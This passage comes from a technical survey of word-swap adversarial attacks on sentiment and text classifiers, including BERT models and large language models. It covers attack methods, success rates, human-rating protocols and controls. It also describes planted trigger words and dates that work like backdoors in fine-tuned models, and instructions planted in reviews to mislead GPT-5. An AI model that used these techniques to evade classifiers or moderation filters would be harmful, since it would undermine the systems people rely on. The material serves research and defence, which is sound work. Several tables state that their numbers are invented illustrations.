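2. After the attack, the tester mixes the flipped texts with unaltered reviews in random order and gives them to new raters. The raters don't know the classifier's predictions or which texts are altered, and nobody sees two versions of the same review.
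3. The raters label each text as positive, negative or unclear, then say whether it looks computer-altered.
4. Only after that do they see the original and altered versions side by side, with the changes highlighted. They rate whether the changes preserve the meaning and note any changed facts.

The fourth step needs easy test questions. Hauser and colleagues included pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", which should pass, and "good" and "bad", which should fail. In a trial run, many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence without meaning the same thing.

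We need raters' answers on unaltered reviews to interpret their answers about suspicious texts. When Morris and colleagues mixed real reviews with ones altered by TextFooler, raters flagged 57% of the altered reviews as computer-altered, but also 19% of the real ones.

The tester should report how far the raters agree, because an average can hide a lot of disagreement. In the study by Morris and colleagues, only about five of the ten raters, on average, chose the most common of the five answers. For labels, a standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

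$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 90% of the texts. If each calls half the texts positive, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each calls 90% of the texts negative, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44. A balanced sample therefore makes the ratings more informative.

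The last task is to recount the attack's successes, keeping only flips for which most raters still gave the original label. The following numbers are invented:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews attacked | 180 | 180 |
| Predictions flipped | 90 | 72 |
| Flips where raters kept the original label | 45 | 60 |
| Success rate before the recount | 50% | 40% |
| Success rate after the recount | 25% | 33% |

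Attack A looks better only before people read its texts. The tester counts invalid flips as failures and still divides by all 180 reviews, which gives A a success rate of 45 out of 180, or 25%. Removing A's 45 invalid texts from the total as well would raise the rate to 45 out of 135, or 33%, and hide most of the difference between the attacks.

If rating every flip is too expensive, the tester can rate a random sample and multiply the attack's flip rate by the share of sampled flips that raters accept. If an attack flips 40% of the reviews and raters accept 75 of 100 sampled flips, the recounted rate is 30%. The sampling error in the ratings alone gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 33%. Recounting is also useful with the stricter requirement that the meaning is preserved, and separately for texts in which the attack swapped only non-keywords.

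The recount may understate what an attack can do, because the search stops at the first flip. If that flip depends on "whiner", the attack does not go on to test whether a better word would also have worked. The tester can ban the swaps that raters rejected and run the attack again on those reviews, then have people rate any new flips.

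## How often the swaps succeed and what a success shows

Lam and colleagues compared the TOKI-guided attack with A2T on several sentiment classifiers. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of attacked texts whose prediction the attack flips. Nobody had checked whether the original labels were still correct for the texts whose predictions flipped.

| Target | TOKI-guided attack | A2T | Gain in points |
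|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 80.0% | 65.0% | 15.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 36.2% | 18.7% | 17.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 50.0% | 33.4% | 16.6 |
| A simple network for film reviews | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0 |

The TOKI-guided attack nearly doubled A2T's success rate on Amazon reviews. It did not improve on A2T against the simple network, where A2T's success rate was already within 0.6 points of the maximum.

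It also changed fewer words, with an average of 7.47 changes per IMDB review compared with 9.79 for A2T. Lam and colleagues describe the reduction as up to 1.34 changes, but their own IMDB result is a reduction of 2.32. If the averages cover only successful attacks, even 2.32 may be too low, because the TOKI-guided attack also flips reviews that A2T fails to flip, and those probably need more changes. Counting changes only in reviews that both attacks flip would be fairer.

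Someone repeating the IMDB comparison wouldn't need a huge sample. With $n$ reviews for each attack, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.65 \times 0.35}{n}}$$

or about 4.4 points for 200 reviews, so a gap of 15 points would stand out clearly.

### What the comparison leaves open

Lam and colleagues didn't test the two cases of the rule separately, so the whole gain could come from keyword swaps like "entertaining" to "humorous", from which we learn nothing about spurious cue words. To find out, a tester could leave every keyword untouched and replace only non-keywords, once with words from the pools and once with A2T's synonyms.

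The TOKI-guided attack was also compared only with A2T, whose strict limits keep its success rate low. Using the same limits for both attacks fairly compares two sources of replacement words, but it doesn't show how the TOKI-guided attack ranks among attacks in general. It would also be useful to test an attack that draws on the same word pools without sorting them by meaning. If that attack succeeded as often, the gain would come from scoring the words in advance, and sorting would not raise the success rate, though it might still help preserve the text's meaning.

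The kind of word may not matter much by itself. In the attacks that Mozes and colleagues studied, the share of replaced words with a sentiment value didn't differ significantly between successful and failed attempts. This is only indirect evidence, because those attacks didn't search for non-keywords strongly linked to the other class.

Lam and colleagues ran both attacks with A2T's defaults, which in TextAttack prevent swaps of stop words such as "the" and "through". The published success rates may therefore understate how often non-keyword swaps can fool a classifier that relies on such words.

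### Swapping topical words between genres

A cruder swap between classes was much less effective. In *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*, Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021) attacked classifiers that sort texts into ten genres, including news, fiction, adverts and reviews. They built the classifiers on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT.

The attack used a list of the words with the highest tf-idf scores in each genre. A word scores high if it is frequent in one group of texts and rare elsewhere. The list for adverts began with "viagra" and "cialis", and the list for reviews included "google", "home" and "shoes". The attack replaced some or all of the listed words in a text with words from the list of another genre chosen at random.

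| Attack | English texts flipped | Russian texts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping 10% of the listed words | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Swapping 50% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Swapping all of them | 15.5% | 10.0% |
| TextFooler, with 15 to 50 candidates per word | 32.9–36.2% | 47.4–51.4% |

These percentages look low partly because of how Lepekhin and Sharoff calculated them. TextFooler attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, but the Russian percentages match a total of 1,447, the size of the whole training set. Judging by other counts in the study, the classifiers mislabelled about 550 of these texts before any attack, so TextFooler seems to have flipped at least 77% of the Russian texts it could attack. The same arithmetic gives at least 71% for English, and about 34% for the full keyword swap if that attack also skipped mislabelled texts. The keyword swap still flips less than half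 as many English texts as TextFooler.

The words on these lists were mostly topical, so many of them would count as non-keywords in TOKI's terms. Swapping them likely achieved so little partly because tf-idf only counts words in the training texts. "Shoes" can be typical of reviews without affecting the classifier, whereas a word enters one of TOKI's pools only if it contributed to actual predictions. Choosing the genre at random probably weakened the attack as well, because one new word may push the prediction towards fiction and the next towards law. With two sentiment classes, every push away from the predicted class helps the attack. The keyword swap also didn't search for the replacement that worked best in each text.

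The genre result is therefore weak evidence against the TOKI-guided attack. It is better evidence that an attacker needs to measure which words the classifier uses, not just find correlations in the data.

### Attacks that flip almost every review

Two later attacks also prepare lists of strong words in advance. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, allow only one word of a text to change. They begin with a measure of how many texts a given word can flip:

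$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{correctly classified texts that } w \text{ can flip}}{\text{all correctly classified texts}}$$

A word counts as flipping a text if substituting it for a single word in the text changes the prediction. Computing this exactly for a BERT classifier of short film reviews took 115 hours on a graphics processor, because it required trying every word in the vocabulary in every position.

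Of the words in the classifier's vocabulary, 95% could each flip its prediction on at least 12.4% of the reviews when swapped in, and the strongest 0.1% could flip as many as 49.4%. The classifier can't have learned a spurious correlation for nearly every word in English. More likely, a word with no link to a class can still flip a prediction by replacing the word that expresses the sentiment. For example, replacing "terrible" with "table" removes the complaint, whatever the classifier has learned about "table".

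SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$ and tries them in different positions. Among the versions that flip the prediction, it picks the one with the best combination of similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 93.5% of the short film reviews and 82.1% of the SST-2 reviews. Human raters thought 93% of its altered film reviews kept their original label, compared with 69% for TextFooler.

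Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, store whole swaps instead of single words. They started with the 200 most frequent words in IMDB reviews, leaving out stop words and names, and ran a modified TextFooler on reviews that contained them. For each swap from $w$ to $w'$ that helped to flip a review, they calculated

$$\text{Score} = C + L + F - S \pm \epsilon$$

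Here $C$ is the drop in the classifier's confidence, and $L$ is the LIME score adapted to swaps. $F$ is the number of times the swap flipped a label, divided by the number of times the attack replaced $w$ with any word. $S$ is a penalty for changing the meaning, and the last term, $\epsilon$, rewards or penalises a swap according to its results in earlier attacks.

The result is two dictionaries, one for positive reviews and one for negative. One entry changes "brilliant" to "brainy" in a positive review. To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring swaps until the label flips, up to a maximum of 30, then undoes any that were not needed.

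On 1,000 IMDB reviews, this attack had a 99.7% success rate, changing 5.35% of the words and using an average of 27.49 queries per review. Five annotators gave the original label to an average of 95.6 of 100 altered texts, but described the writing as "clunky" and "unnatural".

The 27 queries don't include the work of building the dictionaries, or the 2,000 earlier attacks on test reviews that Enhos and colleagues used to refine the scores. Without those earlier attacks, the success rate was 98.5% with 29 queries, so refining the scores helped only a little. The attack also worked when the dictionary came from a different model. Swaps collected from BERT flipped the predictions of two older types of network on 96% to 99% of reviews, though Enhos and colleagues note that such networks are easier to fool.

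The success rate is not strong evidence for the attack, because the target classifier was a weak test. Enhos and colleagues trained their BERT classifier on only 1,000 reviews, and five of the eight rival attacks also succeeded on more than 97% of the texts. The more interesting result is that the attack used fewer queries than its rivals. The closest, E2A, needed 39 queries, and TextFooler needed 107.

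The dictionary's main source words also exclude stop words and names, so it isn't designed to find spurious cue words such as "through" or "seagal". An auditor may therefore learn little about either word from whether a classifier passes or fails this attack.

### Why the rates can't be put in one ranking

It would be tempting to conclude that the attack by Enhos and colleagues, at 99.7%, beats the TOKI-guided attack, at 80.0%. Both figures are for IMDB reviews. But the same attack can get very different results in different studies:

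| Attack and texts | Yoo and Qi | Other study |
|---|---|---|
| A2T, IMDB | 42.9% | 65.0% (Lam and colleagues) |
| A2T, short film reviews | 20.9% | 33.4% (Lam and colleagues) |
| TextFooler, IMDB | 85.0% | 99.0% (Enhos and colleagues) |
| TextFooler, short film reviews | 91.6% | 72.4% (Xu and colleagues) |
| BAE, short film reviews | 52.6% | 41.3% (Xu and colleagues) |
| Particle swarm attack, IMDB | 43.8% | 100% (Enhos and colleagues) |

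The particle swarm attack's success rate rises from below 50% to 100%. On IMDB, A2T's success rate rises by 22 points between studies, which is more than the TOKI-guided attack's lead over A2T within one study.

Several things probably contribute to these differences. Yoo and Qi trained their IMDB classifiers on 20,000 reviews, 20 times as many as Enhos and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues count a flip only if the new text's similarity to the original is above 0.8, which may be why TextFooler does worse in their study. Query limits matter too, since the particle swarm attack averaged more than 100,000 queries per review when it reached a 100% success rate.

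Studies that use the same dataset may still use texts of different lengths. TextFooler took 107 queries per IMDB review in the study by Enhos and colleagues, but 1,134 in the one by Jin and colleagues. The attack scores words by deleting each one in turn, which could use up most of those 107 queries on a typical IMDB review before it tried a single replacement. Enhos and colleagues may have used shorter texts or counted queries differently.

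These differences have misled researchers about which attack is better. Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful versions of a text. But TextFooler had looser limits on similarity. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods with the same limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often.

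Some researchers report accuracy after the attack instead of the success rate. If the classifier's original accuracy is $A$ and an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of the correctly labelled texts, the accuracy afterwards is

$$A_{\text{after}} = A\,(1 - s)$$

A classifier that starts at 94% accuracy and loses 42.9% of its correct labels ends at about 54%. One that starts at 75% and loses 30% ends slightly lower, at 52.5%, even though the attack succeeded less often. A report should give both $A$ and $s$, along with the number of texts and all the limits on the attack.

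### A failed attack doesn't clear a model

Synonym attacks did not change the classifier's prediction for one negative Amazon review, even though that prediction relied most on "back", "the", "anything" and "through", which are unrelated to the complaint.

A synonym attack tests a classifier only on the swaps it can make. The words "the" and "through" have no good synonyms, and many attacks don't change them anyway. If the classifier bases its decision on "through", the label may stay the same however many words of complaint the attack replaces. The prediction can then look robust because it relies on a word that the attack can't change.

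A low success rate has at least two possible explanations. The classifier may respond to the sentiment of the review, or it may rely on cue words that the attack can't replace. To tell these apart, a tester can list the words with the highest importance scores in the reviews whose classification didn't change, then check how many of those words the attack was allowed to replace. If most weren't allowed, those reviews should count as untested.

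### A flip doesn't prove a shortcut

Suppose changing "theatre" to "cinema" in a negative review makes the classifier label it positive. If people still read the review as negative, the classifier has made a mistake. But the mistake doesn't show that the classifier learned a spurious correlation between "cinema" and praise.

The review may simply have been a close call. With two classes, the classifier's confidence in its prediction can be written as a margin,

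$$m = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the predicted class. A swap that lowers this quantity by $d$ flips the prediction if $d > m$. At a probability of 0.52 the margin is only 0.08, so almost any change could do it. At 0.99 the margin is 4.6. A word swap with $d = 2$ in every review would reveal a strong cue word, but it would flip only the reviews with a probability below about 0.88. For finding shortcuts, the average of $d$ over many reviews is more useful than the number of flips.

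Some published flips are hard to explain by a link between a word and a class. Morris and colleagues give an example in which changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." flipped the prediction from negative to positive. Perhaps "films" is more common in positive reviews, but one example isn't enough to establish that.

Lepekhin and Sharoff found similar cases with a genre classifier. In an appeal for donations, TextFooler changed "this charity" to "that charity", and the predicted genre went from promotion to argument. In texts of the same genre, the attack sometimes succeeded by changing "have" to "be" and sometimes by doing the reverse. If the classifier had learned that one of these words was typical of the genre, we would expect the swaps to go mainly in one direction. Lepekhin and Sharoff suggest that the model's parameters are unstable, so that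 small changes in the text can cause large changes in the output.

Rare words are another possible cause. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions* compared how often the words involved in attacks occur in the training data.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that the new words were rarer on average than the words they replaced, in every dataset and attack it covered. This held even after excluding new words that never occurred in the training data. A classifier has little chance to learn what a rare word implies about sentiment, so it may misclassify a text containing "brainy" even if it never linked the word to complaints.

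Awkward writing doesn't seem to fully explain the classifier's mistakes. Enhos and colleagues examined 500 altered sentences and found that the classifier labelled many unnatural ones correctly and got some natural ones wrong. Unnatural text could still make a mistake more likely, and they measured naturalness only by how common each pair of neighbouring words was.

### Controls for the swap

To show that the link between a word and a class caused the flips, a tester needs to compare the attack with swaps that lack this link. Each control replaces the same word in the same review and obeys the same limits on grammar and similarity:

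| Control | Replacement word | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random swap | Any word of the same part of speech that is in none of the pools | Any change at this point flips the review |
| Same-class swap | A strong non-keyword from the pool for the predicted class | Any strong cue word flips the review, whichever class it supports |
| Frequency swap | A word about as common in the training data as the attack's word, chosen without regard to class | Rare words confuse the classifier |

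The random swap needs as many tries as the attack. For short film reviews, the results of Xu and colleagues imply that an average word from the vocabulary can flip 16.2% of the texts if it may go in any position. If words succeeded independently of each other, at least one of 20 random words would flip

$$1 - (1 - 0.162)^{20} \approx 97\%$$

of the reviews. The true figure would be lower, because the same borderline reviews tend to flip each time, and a control that has to replace a particular non-keyword would do worse still. But an attack that tries 20 words can't be compared fairly with a control that tries one.

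The same-class swap should rarely flip the prediction. If "theatre" supports the negative class, replacing it with another strong non-keyword for that class should leave the prediction negative. Frequent flips would mean that the pool scores don't carry over to new reviews, or that the damage to the sentence affects the prediction more than the choice of word does. This control also gives the tester a quick check on the pools before running the full attack.

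The frequency swap is probably the hardest control to beat. A pool can contain rare words with high average scores, so a tester who skips this control could mistake a general weakness with rare words for a set of shortcuts. Choosing by frequency alone will sometimes pick a word that expresses praise or complaint, which the tester should exclude because it could change the sentiment.

Here is how the results might look for 200 negative reviews, with one non-keyword replaced in each. The numbers are invented.

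| Replacement | Reviews flipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong non-keyword for the positive class | 60 | 30% |
| Random swap | 24 | 12% |
| Same-class swap | 10 | 5% |
| Frequency swap | 36 | 18% |

The attack changes the classifier's prediction for 30% of the reviews, but swaps using equally common words with no selected link to a class change it for 18%. Only the difference of 12 percentage points is evidence that the link matters.

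Because all the swaps use the same reviews, the tester can also compare them review by review. Suppose 28 reviews flip with both the attack's word and the frequency swap, 32 flip only with the attack's word, and 8 flip only with the frequency swap. If the link to the positive class made no difference, the 40 reviews that flip with only one of the two should split roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 32 to 8 would then occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

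The tester must run the controls on all 200 reviews, including those the attack failed to flip. On the 60 successes alone, the attack's success rate is 100% by definition, so almost any control would look worse.

Another useful test is to reverse the swap. If "cinema" pushes the classifier towards positive and "theatre" pushes it towards negative, then changing "cinema" to "theatre" in positive reviews should lower the positive probability. Enhos and colleagues found little such symmetry. When they reversed the swaps that had flipped positive reviews and compared them with the swaps that had flipped negative ones, the two lists shared only 5.37% of their combined entries.

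The search started mainly from the 200 most frequent words, so it would often find "brilliant" to "brainy" but seldom try the reverse. Finding few swaps that work in both directions therefore isn't strong evidence against cue words. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing pairs of common words and measuring $d$ in both directions.

The last check is to compare how often the word appears in positive and negative training reviews. If "cinema" beats the controls and also appears more often in positive reviews, a spurious correlation is a good explanation for the flips. If it appears equally often in both, the classifier may have picked up the association from the general text BERT was first trained on, or from words that tend to occur near "cinema". Rebalancing the reviews wouldn't help in that case, because "cinema" is already evenly split between them.

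## Whether large language models have the same weakness

Nearly all the success rates so far come from BERT-generation classifiers, which engineers fine-tune on thousands of labelled reviews. By 2026 a company can also classify reviews with a large language model, a much bigger model trained to continue text of all kinds. The company can ask the model directly whether a review is positive, put a few labelled reviews in the prompt first, or fine-tune the model on its own reviews.

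The source of spurious cue words would depend on how the model is used. A model asked directly, without examples, could only have learned them from its original training text, which probably includes many reviews with star ratings. A model given labelled reviews in the prompt may also pick up accidental patterns in them. For example, if both positive reviews mention a cinema, the model may treat that as part of the task. Fine-tuning exposes the model to the same accidental links that BERT could learn.

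### Asked directly

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B with rewrites that don't target cue words. Their stronger attack runs several language models in a loop for up to eight rounds. One explains why the target gave its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the meaning is still close to the original.

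On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset. The datasets covered spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, but not sentiment. The rewrites also change whole sentences, and Sultana and colleagues noticed that rewritten hate speech was often milder than the original, so the classifier may be right to change its label.

They also ran an older attack, PromptAttack, which has a language model make typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases without finding out what the target model responds to. It succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts in any dataset. They conclude that modern models resist small edits, but synonym swaps have succeeded much more often in other tests.

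Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, attacked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on SST-2, the set of short film reviews. Since many services return only an answer, their attack asks the model how confident it is. The model gives 20 guesses, each with a confidence from "highest" to "lowest", and the attack converts these into points $\alpha_c$ for each class $c$. The class's share of the points,

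$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

stands in for its probability. The attack picks up to five words at random, tries near-synonyms for each, and keeps a swap if the confidence falls. It flipped 19.7% of Llama's correct labels and 17.9% of Mistral's.

One of their examples praises a film as "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised the estimated probability of a negative label from 0.13 to 0.33, and changing "look" to "heed" raised it to 0.78. The first swap removes some praise and the second produces bad English. A third swap replaced "fanciful" with "awesome", and the estimate rose again, to 0.94. A model that added up word scores should have lowered its estimate. The increases look more like a reaction to a garbled sentence than a learned link between "heed" and complaints, though this is only one example.

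Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) report the highest success rates among these attacks on film reviews in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, which tests GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Their attack gets the target model to label 50 texts, sorts these into three broad groups, and trains a small substitute model to predict the group. It then swaps synonyms into a text to push the substitute's prediction towards the group furthest from that text. The target needs to label only the finished text. On SST-5, which grades film reviews from "very negative" to "very positive", one altered text per review fooled GPT-4o 32.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 50.8%. With five attempts, the rates were 56.1% and 80.7%.

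These rates are hard to interpret because a move from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success, and a stronger synonym can justify that change. Wang and colleagues also ran the attack by Formento and colleagues on SST-5, where it succeeded on 55.6% of texts with GPT-4o and 66.8% with GPT-4.1. That is about three times the attack's rate on Llama 3 8B with two classes. GPT-4o is stronger than Llama 3 8B, so the extra classes are the likelier explanation for the difference.

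When GPT-4o paraphrased the altered texts before classification, the single-attempt attack still succeeded on 26.5% of texts with GPT-4o and 44.3% with GPT-4.1. Paraphrasing should often undo a flip that depended on one exact word, so many of these flips probably come from a change in meaning, or from reviews so close to the border between two grades that any rewording can move them.

The test closest to the TOKI-guided attack is by Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*. They used SHAP, which scores a word by its average contribution across many versions of a text with different words removed. To get scores from GPT-4o-mini, they had it answer with a single digit for the class and read the probabilities that the service reports for each digit. They averaged the scores over a separate set of texts. To push a text from class A to class B, they ranked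 its words by

$$\Delta S(w) = S_A(w) - S_B(w)$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are a word's average scores for the two classes. In a news item about school funding in New York, "state" scored 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business, a difference of 0.040. Replacing it with "commonwealth" changed the label from world news to business.

This attack compares classes when it chooses which word to remove, but it replaces that word with an ordinary synonym. The TOKI-guided attack would instead look for a replacement that the model links to business. The data also covered news topics, not sentiment.

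| Attack | Model | Task | Texts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formento and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Film reviews, two classes | 19.7% |
| Formento and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Film reviews, two classes | 17.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, one attempt | GPT-4o | Film reviews, five grades | 32.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, one attempt | GPT-4.1 | Film reviews, five grades | 50.8% |
| Gniewkowski and colleagues, any wrong class | GPT-4o-mini | News, four topics | 7.65% |
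| Gniewkowski and colleagues, any wrong class | OpenChat | News, four topics | 7.44% |

A fine-tuned BERT did better on the same news items, with only 2.27% flipped. But BERT classified 95% of the news correctly before the attack and the two language models only 85%, so the language models probably had more borderline classifications. On Polish Wikipedia articles, where all three were 99% accurate, the synonym attack flipped 1.68% of the texts for BERT, 0.28% (one article out of 358) for GPT-4o-mini and none for OpenChat. Gniewkowski and colleagues point out that the language models' training data probably included these articles, so this comparison is confounded too.

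### Shown labelled examples in the prompt

A prompt with only a few examples can easily contain perfect cues by accident. Suppose 200 common words each occur in a fifth of all reviews, whatever the sentiment (the numbers are invented). With two positive and two negative examples, a given word has about a 2.6% chance ($0.2^2 \times 0.8^2$) of appearing in both positive ones and neither negative one, so we would expect about five such words per prompt. With four examples of each kind, the expected number falls to about 0.13.

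Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether models use spurious cue words. They added a trigger, such as the word "movie", to the end of the prompt examples with one label, then added it to test reviews with the other label. With four examples in the prompt, the accuracy of OPT-13B, a 2022 model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 96.0% to 75.4% on SST-2. Adding the trigger to only the prompt or only the test reviews changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so the drop came mainly from the link between the trigger and the label.

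Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results only partly support this. The smallest model, GPT-2 base, lost little accuracy to the word trigger because its accuracy was already close to chance. On a second set of film reviews, the four OPT models lost 16.2, 13.7, 12.5 and 15.6 points, in order of size. The largest model stands out on SST-2 and on product reviews, where it lost 24.4 points and the next largest only 5.4.

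They also varied how many of eight examples contained a trigger sentence. Putting it in one example caused a large drop, larger than putting it in four. This is surprising, and I'd want to see it repeated before relying on it. Adding more examples to the prompt generally reduced the drop, which fits the arithmetic above.

Later work found the same kind of problem in other tasks. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested models on natural language inference and found that they often did worse with labelled examples than without any. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, adds that models can pick up a topic, a writing style or the more frequent label from the examples. An auditor cannot tell from either result how often a current model would misjudge a review because of an ordinary word in its prompt.

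### Fine-tuned on labelled reviews

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, sorted shortcuts into three kinds: the occurrence of particular words, the style of the text, and the concepts it discusses. They planted examples of each in training data. In the simplest case, they added "honestly" to Yelp reviews more often as the rating rose, from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star ones. They fine-tuned each model on these reviews, then tested it on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed.

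The table shows how far macro F1 fell between the two tests on Yelp. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each star rating equal weight.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| "Honestly" or one of 14 similar phrases | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| A country rather than a city | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Formal rather than casual style | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

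The Llama models usually relied on the planted words less than BERT did. Llama 2 13B was a large exception with "honestly", but Zhou and colleagues don't mark that drop as statistically significant, so its results may have varied a lot between runs. On a dataset of emotions, the same model had the smallest drop of the four for "honestly". Llama 3 8B was barely affected by the planted phrases and place names on Yelp but was the worst of the four on formal style, possibly because a better model detects subtler patterns.

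A stronger planted cue can determine almost all of a model's predictions. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They inserted one date into every training text of one class. When they inserted a date into all 25,000 test texts, the model assigned 24,686 of them to that class. When they put the dates in the other class's training texts instead, the model assigned 24,488 test texts to that class.

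The researchers planted this cue themselves, and ordinary words are much weaker cues. They showed this by measuring the conditional entropy $H(y \mid t)$, the uncertainty about the label $y$ that remains once we know the text contains the word $t$. With two equally common classes, it is 1 bit if the word is unrelated to the label and 0 if it determines the label. In unaltered IMDB reviews, most words left the label highly uncertain. If 60% of the reviews containing a word are positive, as might be true of "cinema", its entropy is 0.97 bits. The planted date's entropy is close to 0. The experiment therefore shows that one word can control a fine-tuned model, but not that words like "through" normally do.

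Names are a more realistic cue than dates because they can pass for part of the review. Mateos Salles and colleagues planted "Einstein" and "Tokyo" as cues for the two classes of SST-2. When a language model paraphrased the texts, it kept the names about 76% of the time, and the manipulation still succeeded in 83% of cases.

They also compared models of different sizes on IMDB reviews. In half the reviews of one class, they planted dates that made up a tenth of the text's length. They then subtracted each model's accuracy on clean test reviews from its accuracy on test reviews with the dates. With the smallest LoRA setting, the gap was 20.1 points for a model with 22 million parameters and only 0.95 for Llama 3 8B. A separate run with Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, gave a gap of 12.3 points.

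A model can follow the dates and still show only a small gap. In this test the dates agree with the correct label, so they can raise accuracy only on reviews the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 4% of clean reviews, and a quarter of the test reviews contain dates. If it followed the dates completely, it would correct only the mistakes in that quarter, a gain of about 1 percentage point. To find out whether Llama 3 8B follows the dates, a tester would have to put them in reviews of the opposite class.

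### Whether size and instructions help

Size alone gives no reliable protection. The largest OPT model was the most easily misled by examples on two datasets, and the Llama results change with the cue. Nor did GPT-4.1 clearly improve on GPT-4o in the tests by Wang and colleagues: some attacks fooled it more often and others less. (Their table gives identical GPT-4.1 results on both datasets for two of the attacks, probably a copying error, so those two comparisons are best ignored.)

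How a company uses the model probably matters more. A model given only an instruction has no labelled reviews from which to learn that "theatre" goes with complaints, and a clear instruction specifies what to judge. The model could still associate Steven Seagal's films with bad reviews, and that could affect a close call. If it is given labelled examples or fine-tuned, its ability to find patterns can lead it to learn spurious cues from that data.

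Telling a model to ignore a cue may not undo what it has learned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on reviews selected so that those mentioning ambiance always had high scores and the rest had low ones. Tags naming the topic made the link easier to learn. The researchers then tested the model on reviews with the link reversed. Adding the sentence "All reviews have a sentiment of 0-4 inclusive, regardless of category" to the test prompt improved most results only slightly.

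Following instructions also creates a different weakness. In *Semantics as a Shield* (2025), reviews containing planted instructions cut GPT-5's accuracy from 93.0% to 47.5%, while the older GPT-4o's fell only from 90.5% to 85.0%. This attack gives the model a command and doesn't rely on a word's accidental link to a class, so these failures aren't evidence of spurious cue words.

### The comparison nobody has run

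No published test has swapped non-keywords between sentiment classes and compared the effect across all three ways of using a large language model. The synonym attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't separate keywords from non-keywords, and in the fine-tuning studies, researchers planted the cues. The rewriting test by Ravuru and Srivastava covered only BERT-type models. The newest large model in the word-swap tests is GPT-4.1, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

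A useful comparison would make the same swap, such as "cinema" for "theatre", in the same reviews for four classifiers: a fine-tuned BERT, a large language model asked directly, the same model with labelled examples, and the same model fine-tuned on BERT's training reviews. For each review $x$ and its altered version $x'$, the tester would measure

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the original label. Frequency swaps would again serve as the control, and repeated runs on unchanged reviews would show how much the model's answers vary anyway.

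If the swap lowers the probability only after fine-tuning, the model probably learned the link from the training reviews. If it has the same effect when the tester asks the model directly, without fine-tuning, the link probably comes from the original training text, and cleaning the company's reviews may not remove it. If the swap affects only BERT, the tester can't rule out the weakness in the large model, which may rely on different cue words. The tester would need to build separate word pools for the large model. Gniewkowski and colleagues have shown that this is possible when a service reports the probabilities of its answers.

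## Reducing a classifier's reliance on spurious words

If the controls confirm that a word-counting classifier treats "through" as a sign of a negative review, its owner can delete the word from the vocabulary. BERT has no equivalent fix, because it combines information from every word in the sentence. Its owner can instead change the training reviews, train on attacked texts, or choose a different training objective. The owner can also check incoming reviews, but this doesn't change the classifier.

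### Adding copies with the opposite sentiment

The word "through" would stop predicting the negative class if it were equally common in positive and negative reviews. One way to balance it is to copy each training review, replace its sentiment words with their opposites and reverse the label. Researchers call such a copy a *counterfactual example*.

Wang and Culotta (2021), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, take the negative Kindle review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", replace "boring" with "interesting", and label the copy positive. A logistic regression had learned to associate "free" with negative reviews, and the pair gives it one example of the word in each class.

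They automate the copying in three steps:

1. They take the words that an ordinary classifier weights most strongly. For each one, they look for two training texts with opposite labels that are nearly identical once the strong word is removed from each, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". If the similarity of what remains is above 0.95, they assume that the word carries the sentiment.
2. They look up its antonyms and keep those that the classifier weights in the opposite direction.
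3. They replace every such word in each training text, reverse the label, and train a new classifier on the originals and the copies together.

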